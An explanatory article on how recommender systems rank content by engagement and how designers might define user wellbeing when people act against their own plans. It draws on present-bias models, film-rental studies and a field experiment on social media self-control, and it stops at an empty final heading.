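# Defining user wellbeing for recommender systems when users act against their own long-term interest

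## What a recommender optimises and what that assumes about its users

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as videos, posts or songs, for a particular user. Recommenders arrange the feeds of Instagram, X and YouTube and the suggestions on Netflix and Amazon, usually without the user typing a query. Their designers must give them an objective, which is a quantity to maximise. On large platforms, this objective is based mostly on engagement, which is measured behaviour such as clicks, watch time and session length. Wellbeing, which economists call welfare, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Engagement can increase while wellbeing falls when people act against their own long-term interest, for instance by staying up watching videos when they had meant to sleep. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked what a recommender should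 aim at in such cases, and what a designer must assume to answer that question.

### From predictions to a ranking

Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast retrieval step then narrows the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a set of candidates. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual size of that set at between a few hundred and a few thousand. For each candidate, a learned model predicts how likely the user is to like it, comment on it or share it, and how long she would spend on it. A formula combines these predictions into one score, and the system sorts the candidates by that score. A final step may reorder the top of the list, for example to stop a single creator from filling it.

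In its simplest form the formula is a weighted sum. For a candidate item *c*,

score(*c*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*c*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*c*) + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ(*c*),

where each *p* is a prediction about the user's response and each *w* is the weight that the platform gives to it. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, reproduces a simplified set of weights from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022). A like counts 1, a comment 3, a share 10 and expected viewing time 4, while there are deductions of 6 for a probable fake account, 7 for low-quality news and 10 for clickbait. Suppose two videos have the invented predictions below, with viewing time in minutes and no suspicion of fake accounts or bad news.

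| Prediction | Weight | Filmed quarrel | Cooking lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability of a comment | 3 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Probability of a share | 10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Expected viewing time | 4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Probability of clickbait | −10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Score | | 4.84 | 4.36 |

The quarrel ranks first. Raising the clickbait deduction from 10 to 15 changes the scores to 3.84 for the quarrel and 4.26 for the cooking lesson, so the cooking lesson ranks first, although no prediction about the user has changed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as "a judgment made by the platform". Data can show that a forecast was wrong, but deciding whether a share should count ten times as much as a like requires first saying what the ranking is for.

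Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the normal course of using a platform that is "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. This definition partly assumes that engagement benefits someone. Using the word only for measured behaviour is safer here, because it leaves open whether a given click is good for anybody.

### What platforms say they rank for

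Early consumer recommenders in the mid-2000s mainly optimised for relevance to what a user had searched for or bought. Platforms have since converged on viewing time, completion, shares and comments as the main evidence of what users prefer, according to *Agentic AI* (2026).

X publishes more about its formula than most platforms do. In the documentation for its May 2026 code release, X (2026) describes a model that predicts fifteen responses to each post, including liking it, replying, reposting, lingering on it and following its author. The final score is a weighted sum of these probabilities. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights, which X says are meant to push down content that the user would probably dislike. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. Li and Gao note that the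 weights X published in August 2026 cut the weight of a reply to 5. X could not have derived that change solely from how often people reply.

Instagram's feed also ranks posts by a weighted sum. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), engineers at Meta, explain in *Baseline and Incremental* that the company tunes the weights against a few "north-star" metrics, using an automated search over live traffic. For five of the six ranking changes they studied, the main test was the number of sessions. They regard sessions as the best available proxy for daily active users, and as hard to inflate by reordering posts, since the user has to come back to start each one. The metric used to tune the weights, which is also a measure of behaviour, has a better claim to be called the objective than the score that sorts the posts, because it determines what that score should reward.

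However, Meta does not always put time spent first. It shipped a term that predicts whether a viewer will tap to see more posts like a recommended one, because the term raised a measure of interest in recommended posts by 0.63 percent, even though it lowered time spent in the feed by 0.118 percent. Both effects are small, but somebody had to decide that the gain justified the loss. On the short-video platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment, such trade-offs depend on business goals, which determine the weights on predicted viewing time, likes and shares.

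All this depends heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their main ranking parameters in plain language. It also gives vetted researchers access to non-public data that they need to assess systemic risks, and this may extend to a recommender's code. The public can read such code only where a company releases it, as X has done. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version of X's older repository back from the finished timeline and found thirteen points where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

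In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon objected in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay for the effective altruism community, that the most popular recommenders optimised clicks, time spent and daily users, metrics "only weakly correlated with what users care about". They wanted recommenders to serve a user's "extrapolated volition", meaning what she would want with more information and more time to deliberate. In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was "quite weak and speculative". Their objection, like later ones, requires an independent account of what users care about, because without one nobody can know that clicks correlate weakly with it.

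### One evening and three numbers

Ruth, an invented user, plans at noon to watch 30 minutes of video in the evening. (If she sets a reminder in the app, the app has some record of her plan.) At night she watches 120 minutes. The next morning she says 60 would have been right.

The items a recommender shows Ruth affect how long she watches, though they don't determine it, so its designers have to decide which length to aim for. Optimising for viewing time favours the 120 minutes she watched that night, or more. Her plan at noon to watch for 30 minutes has the advantage that she made it with no video in front of her, but she could not yet know how tired she would be or what would be on. Her verdict the next morning, that 60 minutes would have been right, takes in the whole evening, but she gives it when the enjoyment is over and only the tiredness is left. Averaging the three gives 70 minutes,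 which she never endorsed, and weighting noon, night and morning equally would need justifying like any other choice of weights.

### Three claims inside revealed preference

Inferences from behaviour to wellbeing usually rely on revealed preference, the assumption that what a person chooses shows what that person prefers. Many economists also assume that it shows what is good for them. In *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023), Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argued that designers wrongly make both assumptions whenever they train algorithms on user behaviour. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes ranking systems as assuming, more loosely, that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users "want, need or value". Wants, needs and values are different things, and inferring what is good for Ruth from her viewing record depends on three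 claims that can fail separately.

One assumption is that choice shows preference. If it holds, then when Ruth picks another video over bed at eleven o'clock, she prefers the video at that moment. But people also click out of habit or annoyance, or keep watching because the next item starts by default. On Instagram, the predicted chance of a like correlates at 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking, and Chen and colleagues conclude from this that much of the prediction follows the viewer's habit, whatever the post. Anger may matter as well. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that surveyed 715 X users about their values, then compared the feed of accounts they followed with the feed that X's recommender chose. The recommender was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's stated values. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author,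 thinks that platforms mistake angry engagement for a wish to see more. The comparison establishes a gap between engagement and stated values, but it doesn't establish that the survey answers are closer to what these people prefer, because a person may sensibly want to keep an eye on opinions she rejects.

A different claim is that preferences are stable across occasions. Forecasting Ruth's behaviour tonight requires only that she behave much as she did on similar nights. Treating the forecast as a description of what she wants also requires that a single ranking of the options underlie her behaviour at noon and at night, whatever the setting. Morewedge and colleagues give an example from retirement saving, where people put more aside when the deduction comes out of future raises than when it reduces their present income. An algorithm trained on either arrangement could forecast well under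 that arrangement, but one trained on the first would infer that people like to save, and one trained on the second that they would rather save little.

The remaining claim is that satisfying a preference makes the person better off. Even a perfect record of stable preferences would not show this, because someone can consistently want something and still be worse off for getting it, as a contented heavy smoker may be. The claim is a normative assumption, meaning a premise about what is good or what ought to count, which observing behaviour cannot establish alone. It is also independent of the other two claims. An economist may hold that choices reveal preferences without taking a view on whether satisfying them is good for anyone, and a critic of recommenders may agree that people do well when they get what they prefer but deny that clicks are any guide to what they prefer.

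### The central argument

To choose among Ruth's three numbers, a designer needs a welfare criterion, which is a rule for telling which outcomes are better for a person, even when that person's choices conflict. The argument that behavioural data cannot supply one is as follows.

1. An objective that is meant to serve Ruth must rank outcomes for her. It must place an evening of 30 minutes above or below an evening of 120, or level with it.
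2. Behavioural data rank those outcomes only through her choices.
3. Her choices conflict. At noon she chose 30 over 120, and at night she chose 120 over 30.
4. Nothing in the data settles which of these choices has authority over the other.
5. So the designer must add a premise about what counts.

The conflict in premise 3 follows logically from the choices described, because no single ranking of minutes can put 30 above 120 and also 120 above 30. A designer can restore consistency by giving Ruth two rankings, one for noon and one for night. Data from a thousand more evenings would estimate both rankings more exactly, but would not show which should take priority. Her morning verdict of 60 does not settle this either, because it is a judgement, not a choice. A designer who lets it decide has already assumed that judgements in hindsight outrank what people do.

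The conclusion applies to objectives that claim to serve the user. A company that cares only about revenue needs no view of what is good for Ruth, but then it cannot defend its ranking as good for her. A company that optimises engagement and claims to serve her still needs the premise, and supplies it by treating the 120 minutes as the choice that counts. Letting users decide for themselves also supplies the premise. Vendrov and Nixon imagined a monthly summary from which users would set their ideal division of time between kinds of content. Such a tool would give Ruth's choices at her monthly review priority over her choices at eleven at night, which may well be right but needs an argument.

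Premise 3 is partly empirical, and the next two sections test it using research on present bias (the extra weight people give to immediate rewards) and field evidence on how much social media use goes against users' own plans. Premise 4 depends on whether the same behaviour fits different accounts of what a user wants, and the harm in ignoring it depends on what happens when platforms treat engagement as wellbeing. Premise 2 holds only while designers use behavioural data alone. Surveys and other non-behavioural signals would loosen it, but they require assumptions of their own. The rest of the dispute is about which premise about what counts the designer should add. The candidates include rules that favour some of a person's choices over others, the idea that people have true preferences beneath their mistakes, which Khosrowi and Beck criticise, and theories of wellbeing that aren't based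 on preferences. Each also needs someone with the standing to apply it to Ruth.

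## Present bias: how people come to reverse their own plans

Ruth spent a long evening watching video, against the plan she had made at noon. Economists model people who sincerely make such a plan and break it hours later without having learned anything new. The models start from discounting, which means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. In these models, whether a person keeps to a plan as its date approaches depends on how she discounts.

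### Discounting at a constant rate

Under exponential discounting, each period of delay reduces the value of a benefit by the same proportion. A benefit worth *u* when it arrives is worth δᵗ*u* when it is *t* periods away, where δ (delta) is a positive number no greater than 1. If δ is 0.9 and a period is a day, a benefit counts for 90 percent of its full value if it arrives tomorrow and 81 percent if it arrives the day after.

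Suppose that on Tuesday night Ruth will choose between a video and an early night. The video is worth 5 to her while she watches it, and the sleep is worth 8 on Wednesday. *n* days before Tuesday, she compares 5δⁿ with 8δⁿ⁺¹. Dividing both by δⁿ leaves 5 against 8δ, whatever *n* is, so the option she prefers on Sunday is still the one she prefers on Tuesday night. If δ is 0.9, she compares 5 with 7.2 and sleeps. If δ is 0.5, she compares 5 with 4 and watches the video, as she had planned all along. An exponential discounter can be very short-sighted, but she never drops a plan merely because time has passed.

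The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weight of a benefit depends only on how far off it is, only exponential discounting guarantees that the plan that looks best today will still look best when the time comes to carry it out. With any other kind of discounting, a person may disobey her own plan. If she doesn't foresee this, she keeps making plans and revising them. Strotz thought that a person who does foresee it can either remove some of her later options in advance or settle for the best plan among those she expects to follow.

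### Extra weight on the present

The quasi-hyperbolic model adds one number to the exponential one. Phelps and Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe how a generation weighs its own consumption against that of its descendants, and David Laibson applied it in 1997 to a single person at successive moments. Utility, the economists' measure of what a benefit is worth to someone, counts in full if it comes now. The model multiplies utility that comes *t* periods later by βδᵗ, so that the total is

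*U* = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …).

If β (beta) is 1, the model is the same as exponential discounting. A β below 1 represents present bias by reducing the weight of everything that isn't immediate by the same additional fraction, whether it is a day or a year away.

Suppose Ruth has a β of 0.6 and a δ of 1, so she has no ordinary impatience. On Monday both options are in the future, so the video counts for 0.6 × 5 = 3 and the sleep for 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, and she plans to sleep. On Tuesday night the video is still worth 5 and the sleep 8, but the video is now immediate and counts in full. The sleep is still a day away and counts for 4.8, so she watches the video.

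On Monday β multiplies both sides and cancels out, and she plans to sleep simply because 8 is more than 5. On Tuesday night she watches if 5 is more than 8β, which means that she reverses her plan whenever β is below 5/8, or 0.625. More generally, take a benefit worth *v* now and a rival worth *s* one period later. She plans on the rival if *v* < δ*s* and abandons it if *v* > βδ*s*, so a reversal needs

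βδ*s* < *v* < δ*s*.

With these numbers, Ruth will break her plan for any video worth between 4.8 and 8. She would ignore a video worth less, and she would already have planned to watch one worth more. A recommender can therefore change how often she breaks her plans without changing anything about her, including her β. If the best video on offer used to be worth 4.5 and the recommender finds her one worth 5, she stays up on a night when she would otherwise have gone to bed.

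### What people know about their own bias

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, describe self-control problems as consuming more today than one would have chosen in advance, which fits Ruth's behavior on Tuesday. What she does about it on Monday depends on how she expects to behave. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) distinguish between sophisticated and naive people. As Laibson (2018) explains, a sophisticated person knows that she will remain present-biased and won't carry out her patient plans, whereas a naive person believes that she will carry them out. His example of naivety is a smoker who believes he will quit next week after failing to for years. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2001) added the partially naive person, who expects some present bias but less than she has. For example, her true β might be 0.6 while she believes it is 0.8.

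These beliefs determine whether Ruth wants a commitment device, a restriction that people place on their own future choices. For example, on Monday somebody might offer her a lock that will close the video app on Tuesday night.

- If she is naive, she expects to compare 5 with 8 and go to bed anyway. The lock would change nothing, so she won't give up anything to have it.
- If she is sophisticated, she expects to watch. Seen from Monday, watching is worth 3 and sleeping 4.8, so she would give up as much as 1.8 for the lock.
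- If she is partially naive and thinks her β is 0.61, she expects to compare 5 with 4.88, foresees that she will watch, and wants the lock. If she thinks it is 0.8, she expects 5 against 6.4, declines the lock, and stays up on Tuesday after all.

People want a commitment device only if they have some awareness of their self-control problem, and a little awareness may not be enough. Even a fully sophisticated person may refuse a device if it would also stop her from staying up when she has good reason to. Low demand for commitment is therefore weak evidence that people have no self-control problems.

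High demand for commitment contracts can also mislead, because people sometimes take them up to please the experimenter or through noise in their decisions, a finding by Carrera and others that Allcott and colleagues acknowledge. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, a set of lecture slides by Laibson (2010), summarises a field experiment by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan that is harder to explain in these ways. Workers on piece rates could choose a contract that paid the normal rate if they reached a production target and half the rate if they missed it, so it could never pay them more than the ordinary contract. On days other than payday they chose it 39 percent of the time. They were also 11 percentage points more likely to choose it on the evening before, when the effort still lay ahead. Present bias predicts this difference in timing, which a wish to please the experimenter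 does not obviously explain.

It can be hard to tell from people's choices whether they foresee their own lapses. The same slides report figures by DellaVigna and Malmendier on gym members, who paid an average of $75 a month and went about four times, or about $19 a visit, when they could have paid $10 a visit instead. A naive member might have bought the membership because she expected to go more often. A sophisticated one might have wanted each visit to be free at the door so that she would have one less excuse to skip it.

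### Other reasons for staying up

A record that Ruth watched on Tuesday night isn't enough to establish that she was present-biased, because someone who is only impatient would leave the same record. If β is 1 and δ is 0.6, she compares 5 with 4.8 on Tuesday night and watches, as before. But on Monday, the video is one day away and the sleep is two, so she compares 0.6 × 5 = 3 with 0.36 × 8 = 2.88 and already plans to watch. We can tell the two cases apart by asking her on Monday what she intends to do.

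Ruth may also change her mind because she has learned something. Suppose she planned to sleep because of an early meeting, but a colleague cancels it on Tuesday evening. The sleep is now worth 4 to her, so she watches the video even though she has no present bias. If she would have planned to watch had she heard the news on Monday, the news explains her change of mind. If she is present-biased, she breaks her plan on evenings when she has learned nothing since making it.

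Uncertainty about tomorrow's mood is the hardest of these to rule out. Suppose the video will be worth 9 if Tuesday is miserable and 2 if it isn't, with equal chances. On Monday the video is worth 5.5 on average, less than the 8 for sleep, so she plans to sleep. Tuesday is miserable and she watches, although her β is again 1. To distinguish this from present bias, one can ask her on Monday what she would want *if* the day went badly. Someone who was only unsure of her mood would say the video. Someone with a β of 0.6, for whom the video is worth 5 even after a bad day, would say sleep and then watch anyway. Offering her a free lock is a poorer test, because a person who is unsure of her mood turns it down to keep her options open, and a naive person with severe present bias may turn it down too.

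All these tests need Monday's answers. A recommender that stores only what Ruth watched on Tuesday has no means of running them.

### Films for tonight and films for next week

The choice between serious and easy films is convenient for researchers to study because people often choose a film well before they watch it. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose films either all at once in advance or one at a time. They expected people choosing in advance to pick more "virtues", such as highbrow films, because they would watch most of their choices later. Two experiments with real choices confirmed this, one using films and the other using lottery tickets that either paid out instantly or went into a later draw.

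The film experiment offered 24 titles, including the lowbrow *Four Weddings and a Funeral* and the highbrow *Schindler's List*. According to Laibson's slides, 66 percent of people picked a lowbrow film for that night, 37 percent for the following Wednesday and 29 percent for the Wednesday after. He applies the quasi-hyperbolic model to this pattern using invented values. *Four Weddings* has an immediate benefit of 7, while *Schindler's List* has an immediate benefit of 4 and a delayed one of 4. With β at 1/2 and δ at 1, *Four Weddings* is worth 7 tonight and *Schindler's List* is worth 4 + 2 = 6. For a later date, β halves all the benefits, so *Four Weddings* is worth 3.5 and *Schindler's List* is worth more, at 4.

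Present bias may not account for the whole shift. Read and colleagues also predicted, and found, that people make more varied choices when they choose several things at once. Somebody who has just picked a comedy for tonight may pick a drama for next week for variety. The labels "vice" and "virtue" are also open to doubt. In *More on Netflix*, Farrell (2004) published a message from a reader, Hunt Stilwell, who had given up his Netflix subscription after a similar experience. Stilwell thought the experiment had found a real pattern, but apart from the wasted time, he saw little difference between the downsides of a "vice" film and a "virtue" film. That objection doesn't refute the model, because in Laibson's version the comedy has no delayed downside. The serious film only needs to have more of its benefit later. People's choices can't show whether *Schindler's List* has such a benefit for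 a given viewer.

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern among customers of Quickflix, an Australian postal DVD rental company. Subscribers listed the films they wanted in a queue, kept up to three at home and paid no late fees. They therefore queued films to watch later, then chose which of the films at home to watch now. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months of 2006. The researchers had 145 American volunteers rate a sample of films on a scale from "want" to "should", then used genre, age rating and other attributes to extend the scores to the full catalogue of 17,258.

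Customers kept "should" films slightly longer. A film one standard deviation further towards the "should" end stayed in the home about 2 percent longer. The model's predicted holding time for *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, was 1.5 days longer than for *Alien vs. Predator*. The researchers also checked 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other to see whether the second came back before the first. This happened in 13.3 percent of pairs when the first film was the more serious of the two, and in 11.3 percent when it was the lighter. With controls for film length and differences between customers, the gap was 1.3 percentage points.

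The gap is statistically solid, and Milkman and colleagues consider it conservative because in some pairs the second film can only have arrived after the customer had watched the first. But customers returned films out of order more than a tenth of the time even when present bias should have kept them in order, so most reversals must have had other causes, such as a guest's taste or a long day at work. A designer who treated every departure from a queue as a failure of self-control would be wrong far more often than right. The scores also reflect strangers' judgements of what a film offers, and a Quickflix customer who loved war documentaries may not have felt that she *should* watch one.

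Perhaps people sensibly keep a serious film for the rare evening when they are in the mood for it, which would produce the same delays. Milkman and colleagues reasoned that a sensible habit shouldn't fade with experience, but they found that this one did. The extra holding time fell from about 2.1 to 1.3 percent for a customer with one standard deviation more rental experience than average. This counts in favour of present bias, though experienced customers might equally have become better at predicting their moods. The same test on the order of returns found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

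They also surveyed 121 people who had watched a "want" film before a "should" film they had rented earlier. Of these, 64.5 percent said the "want" film was more appealing at the time, and 31.4 percent said they were saving the "should" film for the right mood. The researchers count the first answer as a sign of procrastination, but someone whose mood had changed since ordering the film could truthfully give the same answer.

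*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) applies the Quickflix result to recommender design. In its model, each item has an "enrichment" *u* and a "temptation" *v* for a given user. She picks the item with the highest λ*u* + (1 − λ)*v*, where λ is the weight she gives to enrichment. Unlike the quasi-hyperbolic model, this formula has no term for delay, so it doesn't by itself explain why she would choose differently a day ahead. But it does explain why she may ignore a list of enriching recommendations. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched after four months, and later saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

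### How large β is, and what it leaves open

Laibson reports that he, Repetto and Tobacman fitted the model to household data on retirement wealth, credit card debt and spending. People in the data saved for old age at moderate returns while borrowing on credit cards at an average of 14 percent interest, which a single constant discount rate has trouble explaining. The best fit was a β of 0.70 and a δ of 0.96 a year, equivalent to discount rates of about 40 percent over the first year and 4 percent a year after that. The standard error on β was 0.11, so the data are compatible with values from about 0.5 to 0.9, which includes values well above and below Ruth's threshold of 0.625. Even an exact figure for household finance would be weak evidence about her behavior in the evenings.

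One reason is that the length of "now" varies from study to study. In that estimate, a period is a year. In an experiment by McClure and others, also in the slides, very thirsty people chose between some juice and twice as much five minutes later. When the first serving was available immediately, 60 percent took it. When both servings were delayed by a further 20 minutes, only 30 percent chose the smaller, earlier one. Present bias operated within minutes in that experiment, and converting one of these results into the other requires deciding how long the present lasts.

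Tests that use money raise further doubts. Richard Thaler found in 1981 that people wanted about $20 in a month in place of $15 today, an annual rate of 345 percent, but only about $100 in ten years, a rate of 19 percent. The answers may be weak evidence of when people want to enjoy themselves, even though the pattern looks like a heavy penalty on anything that isn't immediate, because many of these questions were hypothetical and someone who receives $15 today needn't spend it today. Chabris, Laibson and Schuldt listed such problems in 2009, including distrust of delayed payments and the trouble of collecting them.

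Distrust of delayed payments can by itself produce the same choices as present bias. Suppose a perfectly patient person thinks there is a one in four chance that any delayed payment will never arrive. She would value $20 in a month the same as $15 now, because 0.75 × $20 = $15. If both payments are delayed, they carry the same risk, which cancels out just as β does. An experimenter would therefore estimate her β at 0.75, even though she has no present bias. Choices about juice, films or work avoid part of this problem because people consume the reward or do the work at a known time.

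Even a sound estimate of β only describes how a person's choices shift as a reward gets closer. Calling a β below 1 a mistake is a further claim. In Laibson's example of two films, the benefits of *Schindler's List* add up to 8 without β and those of *Four Weddings* to 7, so watching the comedy tonight looks like an error. With tonight's β applied, the comedy gets 7 and the drama 6, so forcing oneself to watch the drama looks like the error. Two people can agree that β is 1/2 and still disagree about which sum measures the viewer's good.

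One argument for the first sum is that the second ranks the same two films differently depending only on the date. A defender of the second can reply that it is easy to choose three hours of *Schindler's List* for a Wednesday two weeks away. Siding with the earlier plan means adopting what economists call the long-run criterion, which judges outcomes by the preferences a person has before temptation arises. Anwar and colleagues do something close to this when they define enrichment as what users "genuinely wish to optimize" and describe those who give in to temptation as failing to act in their own best interest. Read and colleagues were more cautious. They closed by asking whether choosing films together or one at a time comes nearer to what people "really" want, a question that estimating β cannot answer.

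## How much social media use goes against users' own plans

Allcott and colleagues measured self-control problems in phone use directly, in a field experiment from March to July 2020. They recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention the subject of the study. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an app built for the experiment that recorded which app was on the screen every five seconds.

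The results cover 1,933 people's use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these apps combined. "Social media" is a loose name for the group, because participants spent more time in browsers than in any other app except Facebook, and TikTok was not included.

### Paying people to stop and letting them stop themselves

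The researchers randomised two treatments independently, so some participants received both and some neither. They offered a quarter of the participants a bonus of $50 for every hour by which they cut their average daily use over three weeks, or $2.50 for each hour of use avoided. During those three weeks, this group used the six apps for 56 minutes a day (39 percent) less than the control group. Their use was still 19 minutes a day lower over the next three weeks, without the bonus, and 12 minutes a day lower over the three weeks after that.

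Economists call this habit formation: using something today increases the demand for it later. Habit formation need not be a mistake, since people who practise the piano also come to want to play more. The lingering effect might also come from online friendships lapsing when people stop maintaining them, or from participants learning that they could do without the apps. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

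Participants heard about the bonus three weeks before it began. Someone who took her habits into account would have started cutting down at once, because a weaker habit would make the paid weeks easier. By the researchers' calculation, a fully forward-looking person would have used the apps for 16 minutes a day less during those three weeks. Participants cut their use by about 2 minutes a day in the second half of that period. They cut more in the first half, when preparing for the bonus would have helped least. Yet they knew that habits fade, and when asked, they predicted quite accurately how long the bonus would go on affecting them. Allcott and colleagues attribute this to projection bias, in which people choose as if their future tastes will be like their present ones.

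The second treatment gave 60 percent of participants a Phone Dashboard feature that let them limit their daily time on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people set it in advance. When the time ran out, the app closed, and most people could extend the limit only after a delay of up to 20 minutes, or not at all. Nobody was paid for setting limits, but 89 percent of the group set one tight enough to restrict their use at some point, and 78 percent still had one in the last three weeks. Over twelve weeks, the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. On average, its members would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, although about four in ten would have given up nothing.

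People kept their limits for weeks after the final survey, so they are unlikely to have done so to please the experimenter. The surveys' prompts probably mattered more. They asked people for their ideal screen time and encouraged them to set limits to match, and Allcott and colleagues expect the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. Before the experiment, only 5 percent of the people surveyed used any app to restrict their phone use.

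The limits also reduced total screen time by much less than 22 minutes. Participants spent about 12 of those minutes on other apps on the same phone, and they reported using the six apps for about 4 minutes more on other devices. If Ruth limits YouTube because she wants to sleep, but then plays a game for half an hour, she still hasn't followed her plan, even though she used YouTube less.

### From 22 minutes to 48

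The experiment's main result is an estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate comes from a model, not from an observed fall of 48 minutes. The model assumes that a person in the moment acts as if an hour of use were worth γ (gamma) dollars more than she would have said in advance. Here γ represents the self-control problem, as β does in the quasi-hyperbolic model.

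The effect of the bonus can be used to convert minutes into dollars. If $2.50 an hour removes 56 minutes and demand is linear, removing 60 would take about $2.68 an hour. The limits removed 24.3 minutes in their first three weeks (the 22 is the average over all twelve). A price of 2.68 × 24.3/60, or about $1.09 an hour, would have had the same effect. This is the model's value for γ, assuming the limits removed all of the temptation and nothing else.

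Habit formation then roughly doubles the minutes. From the way the bonus wore off, Allcott and colleagues estimate that an extra minute a day in one three-week period adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next and 0.10 in the one after. Continuing the series, a permanent extra minute adds about 0.49 minutes through habit. Those 0.49 minutes strengthen the habit in turn, and so on, which gives

24.3 × (1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …) = 24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48.

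Dividing 48 by the original 153 minutes gives 31 percent.

Allcott and colleagues regard this figure as conservative, and most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave a larger one. For instance, the limits may not have removed all temptation, since people who extended them presumably still felt some. But the figure may also be too high, because a limit set on Monday will sometimes stop someone who has a good reason to continue on Tuesday, and the model counts those minutes as temptation too.

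The doubling is less certain. If the model is right, the effect of the limits should have grown as habits weakened. Its equations, combined with the published estimates, imply that the reduction should have reached about 41 minutes a day by the last three weeks, but the observed reduction in the final week was 19 minutes. Allcott and colleagues point out this conflict and suggest that habits may respond differently to limits than to prices, or that people's motivation to use the limits may fade faster than their habits do. Either could be true, but the observations support a figure of around 20 minutes, and the other 28 depend on the model.

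People also differ widely around this average. Allcott and colleagues revisited the experiment in a June 2026 policy brief for the Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution. They estimated that self-control problems added under 10 minutes a day to use for 22 percent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 percent. (A working-paper version gives 26 percent for the first group.) These figures are also modelled, based on how tight a limit each person set. The lower end is hard to interpret because someone completely unaware of their self-control problems would see no need for a limit, and so would look the same in the data as someone with perfect self-control.

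### Overuse by whose standard

The 31 percent measures the gap between what people choose the day before and what they choose with the phone in their hands. It is overuse only if the earlier choices are the right standard. Ruth watched for 120 minutes. Judged by her plan at noon, 90 of those minutes (75 percent) were too many. Judged by her view the next morning, half were, and judged by her choice at the time, none were.

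At the start of the experiment, participants also judged their past phone use. Forty-two percent said they had used their phones the right amount over the previous three weeks. Nearly all the rest said too much, and on average wished they had used them 34 percent less. Averaged across the whole sample, the desired reduction was about a fifth. This isn't strictly comparable with the 31 percent, because the question covered all phone use, but it suggests that judging in hindsight could give a smaller estimate of overuse than judging by plans.

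Other limitations apply under either standard. The experiment began in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, and 88 percent of participants said the pandemic had increased their phone use. But the amount they said they wanted to cut down was similar for 2019 and 2020, and the effect of the limits stayed fairly steady as the pandemic changed. Participants had also chosen to join and were not representative of American adults. Reweighting the sample to match the population on traits such as age and education raises the estimate but cannot correct for unrecorded differences.

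Platforms have also changed since 2020. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues highlight the growth of short video and suggest that personalised short-video feeds may be among the most engaging features in social media. Stronger temptation would raise γ, but a better feed might also lead people to plan to watch more. The brief distinguishes features that people would want to restrict if they chose in advance from features so enjoyable that people would allow themselves more time. Both increase viewing time, and the 2020 experiment could not distinguish their effects because it varied payments and limits but did not change the recommenders. It therefore provides no estimate of how many of the 48 minutes come from ranking.

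### A small loss on something people value

The model also gives a dollar value for the overuse. The first unwanted minute costs a person almost nothing, because she was nearly indifferent to it when she planned her day, while the last costs her a net $1.09 an hour. The average loss is half that rate, so 24.3 minutes a day, the estimate before habits are added, costs her about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. Across the 254 million Americans who use social media, the loss is about $20.3 billion a year.

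Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. In the 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues cite estimates of between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in the United States for a single platform. On these figures, people lose far less from overuse than they gain from having the platforms. The loss per hour is small because people didn't value the time much at the margin, and gave up 39 percent of their use for $2.50 an hour.

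The researchers also measured subjective wellbeing, using an index of participants' answers on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety, depression, concentration, distraction and sleep. The bonus raised the index by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores differ). The limits raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. The bonus's effect also falls short of the usual significance threshold once the researchers adjust for having tested several outcomes. Most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

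These measures can give different results and all be correct, because they compare different things. The $4.62 covers only the minutes a person would have cut in advance. Consumer surplus covers all of her use, including the ten minutes she spends hearing from her sister. The wellbeing index compares two groups' feelings over a few weeks, and a message from a sister may matter a great deal to her without changing her answers on a seven-point scale.

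The dollar figures also depend on people knowing what the time is worth to them. Someone who doesn't realise that late scrolling is why she can't concentrate at work will pay too little to prevent it. The index may then detect a harm that her willingness to pay doesn't reflect. The model also doesn't determine whether years of heavy use make people better or worse off, so Allcott and colleagues say they cannot offer a full account of welfare.

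### What happens when people leave

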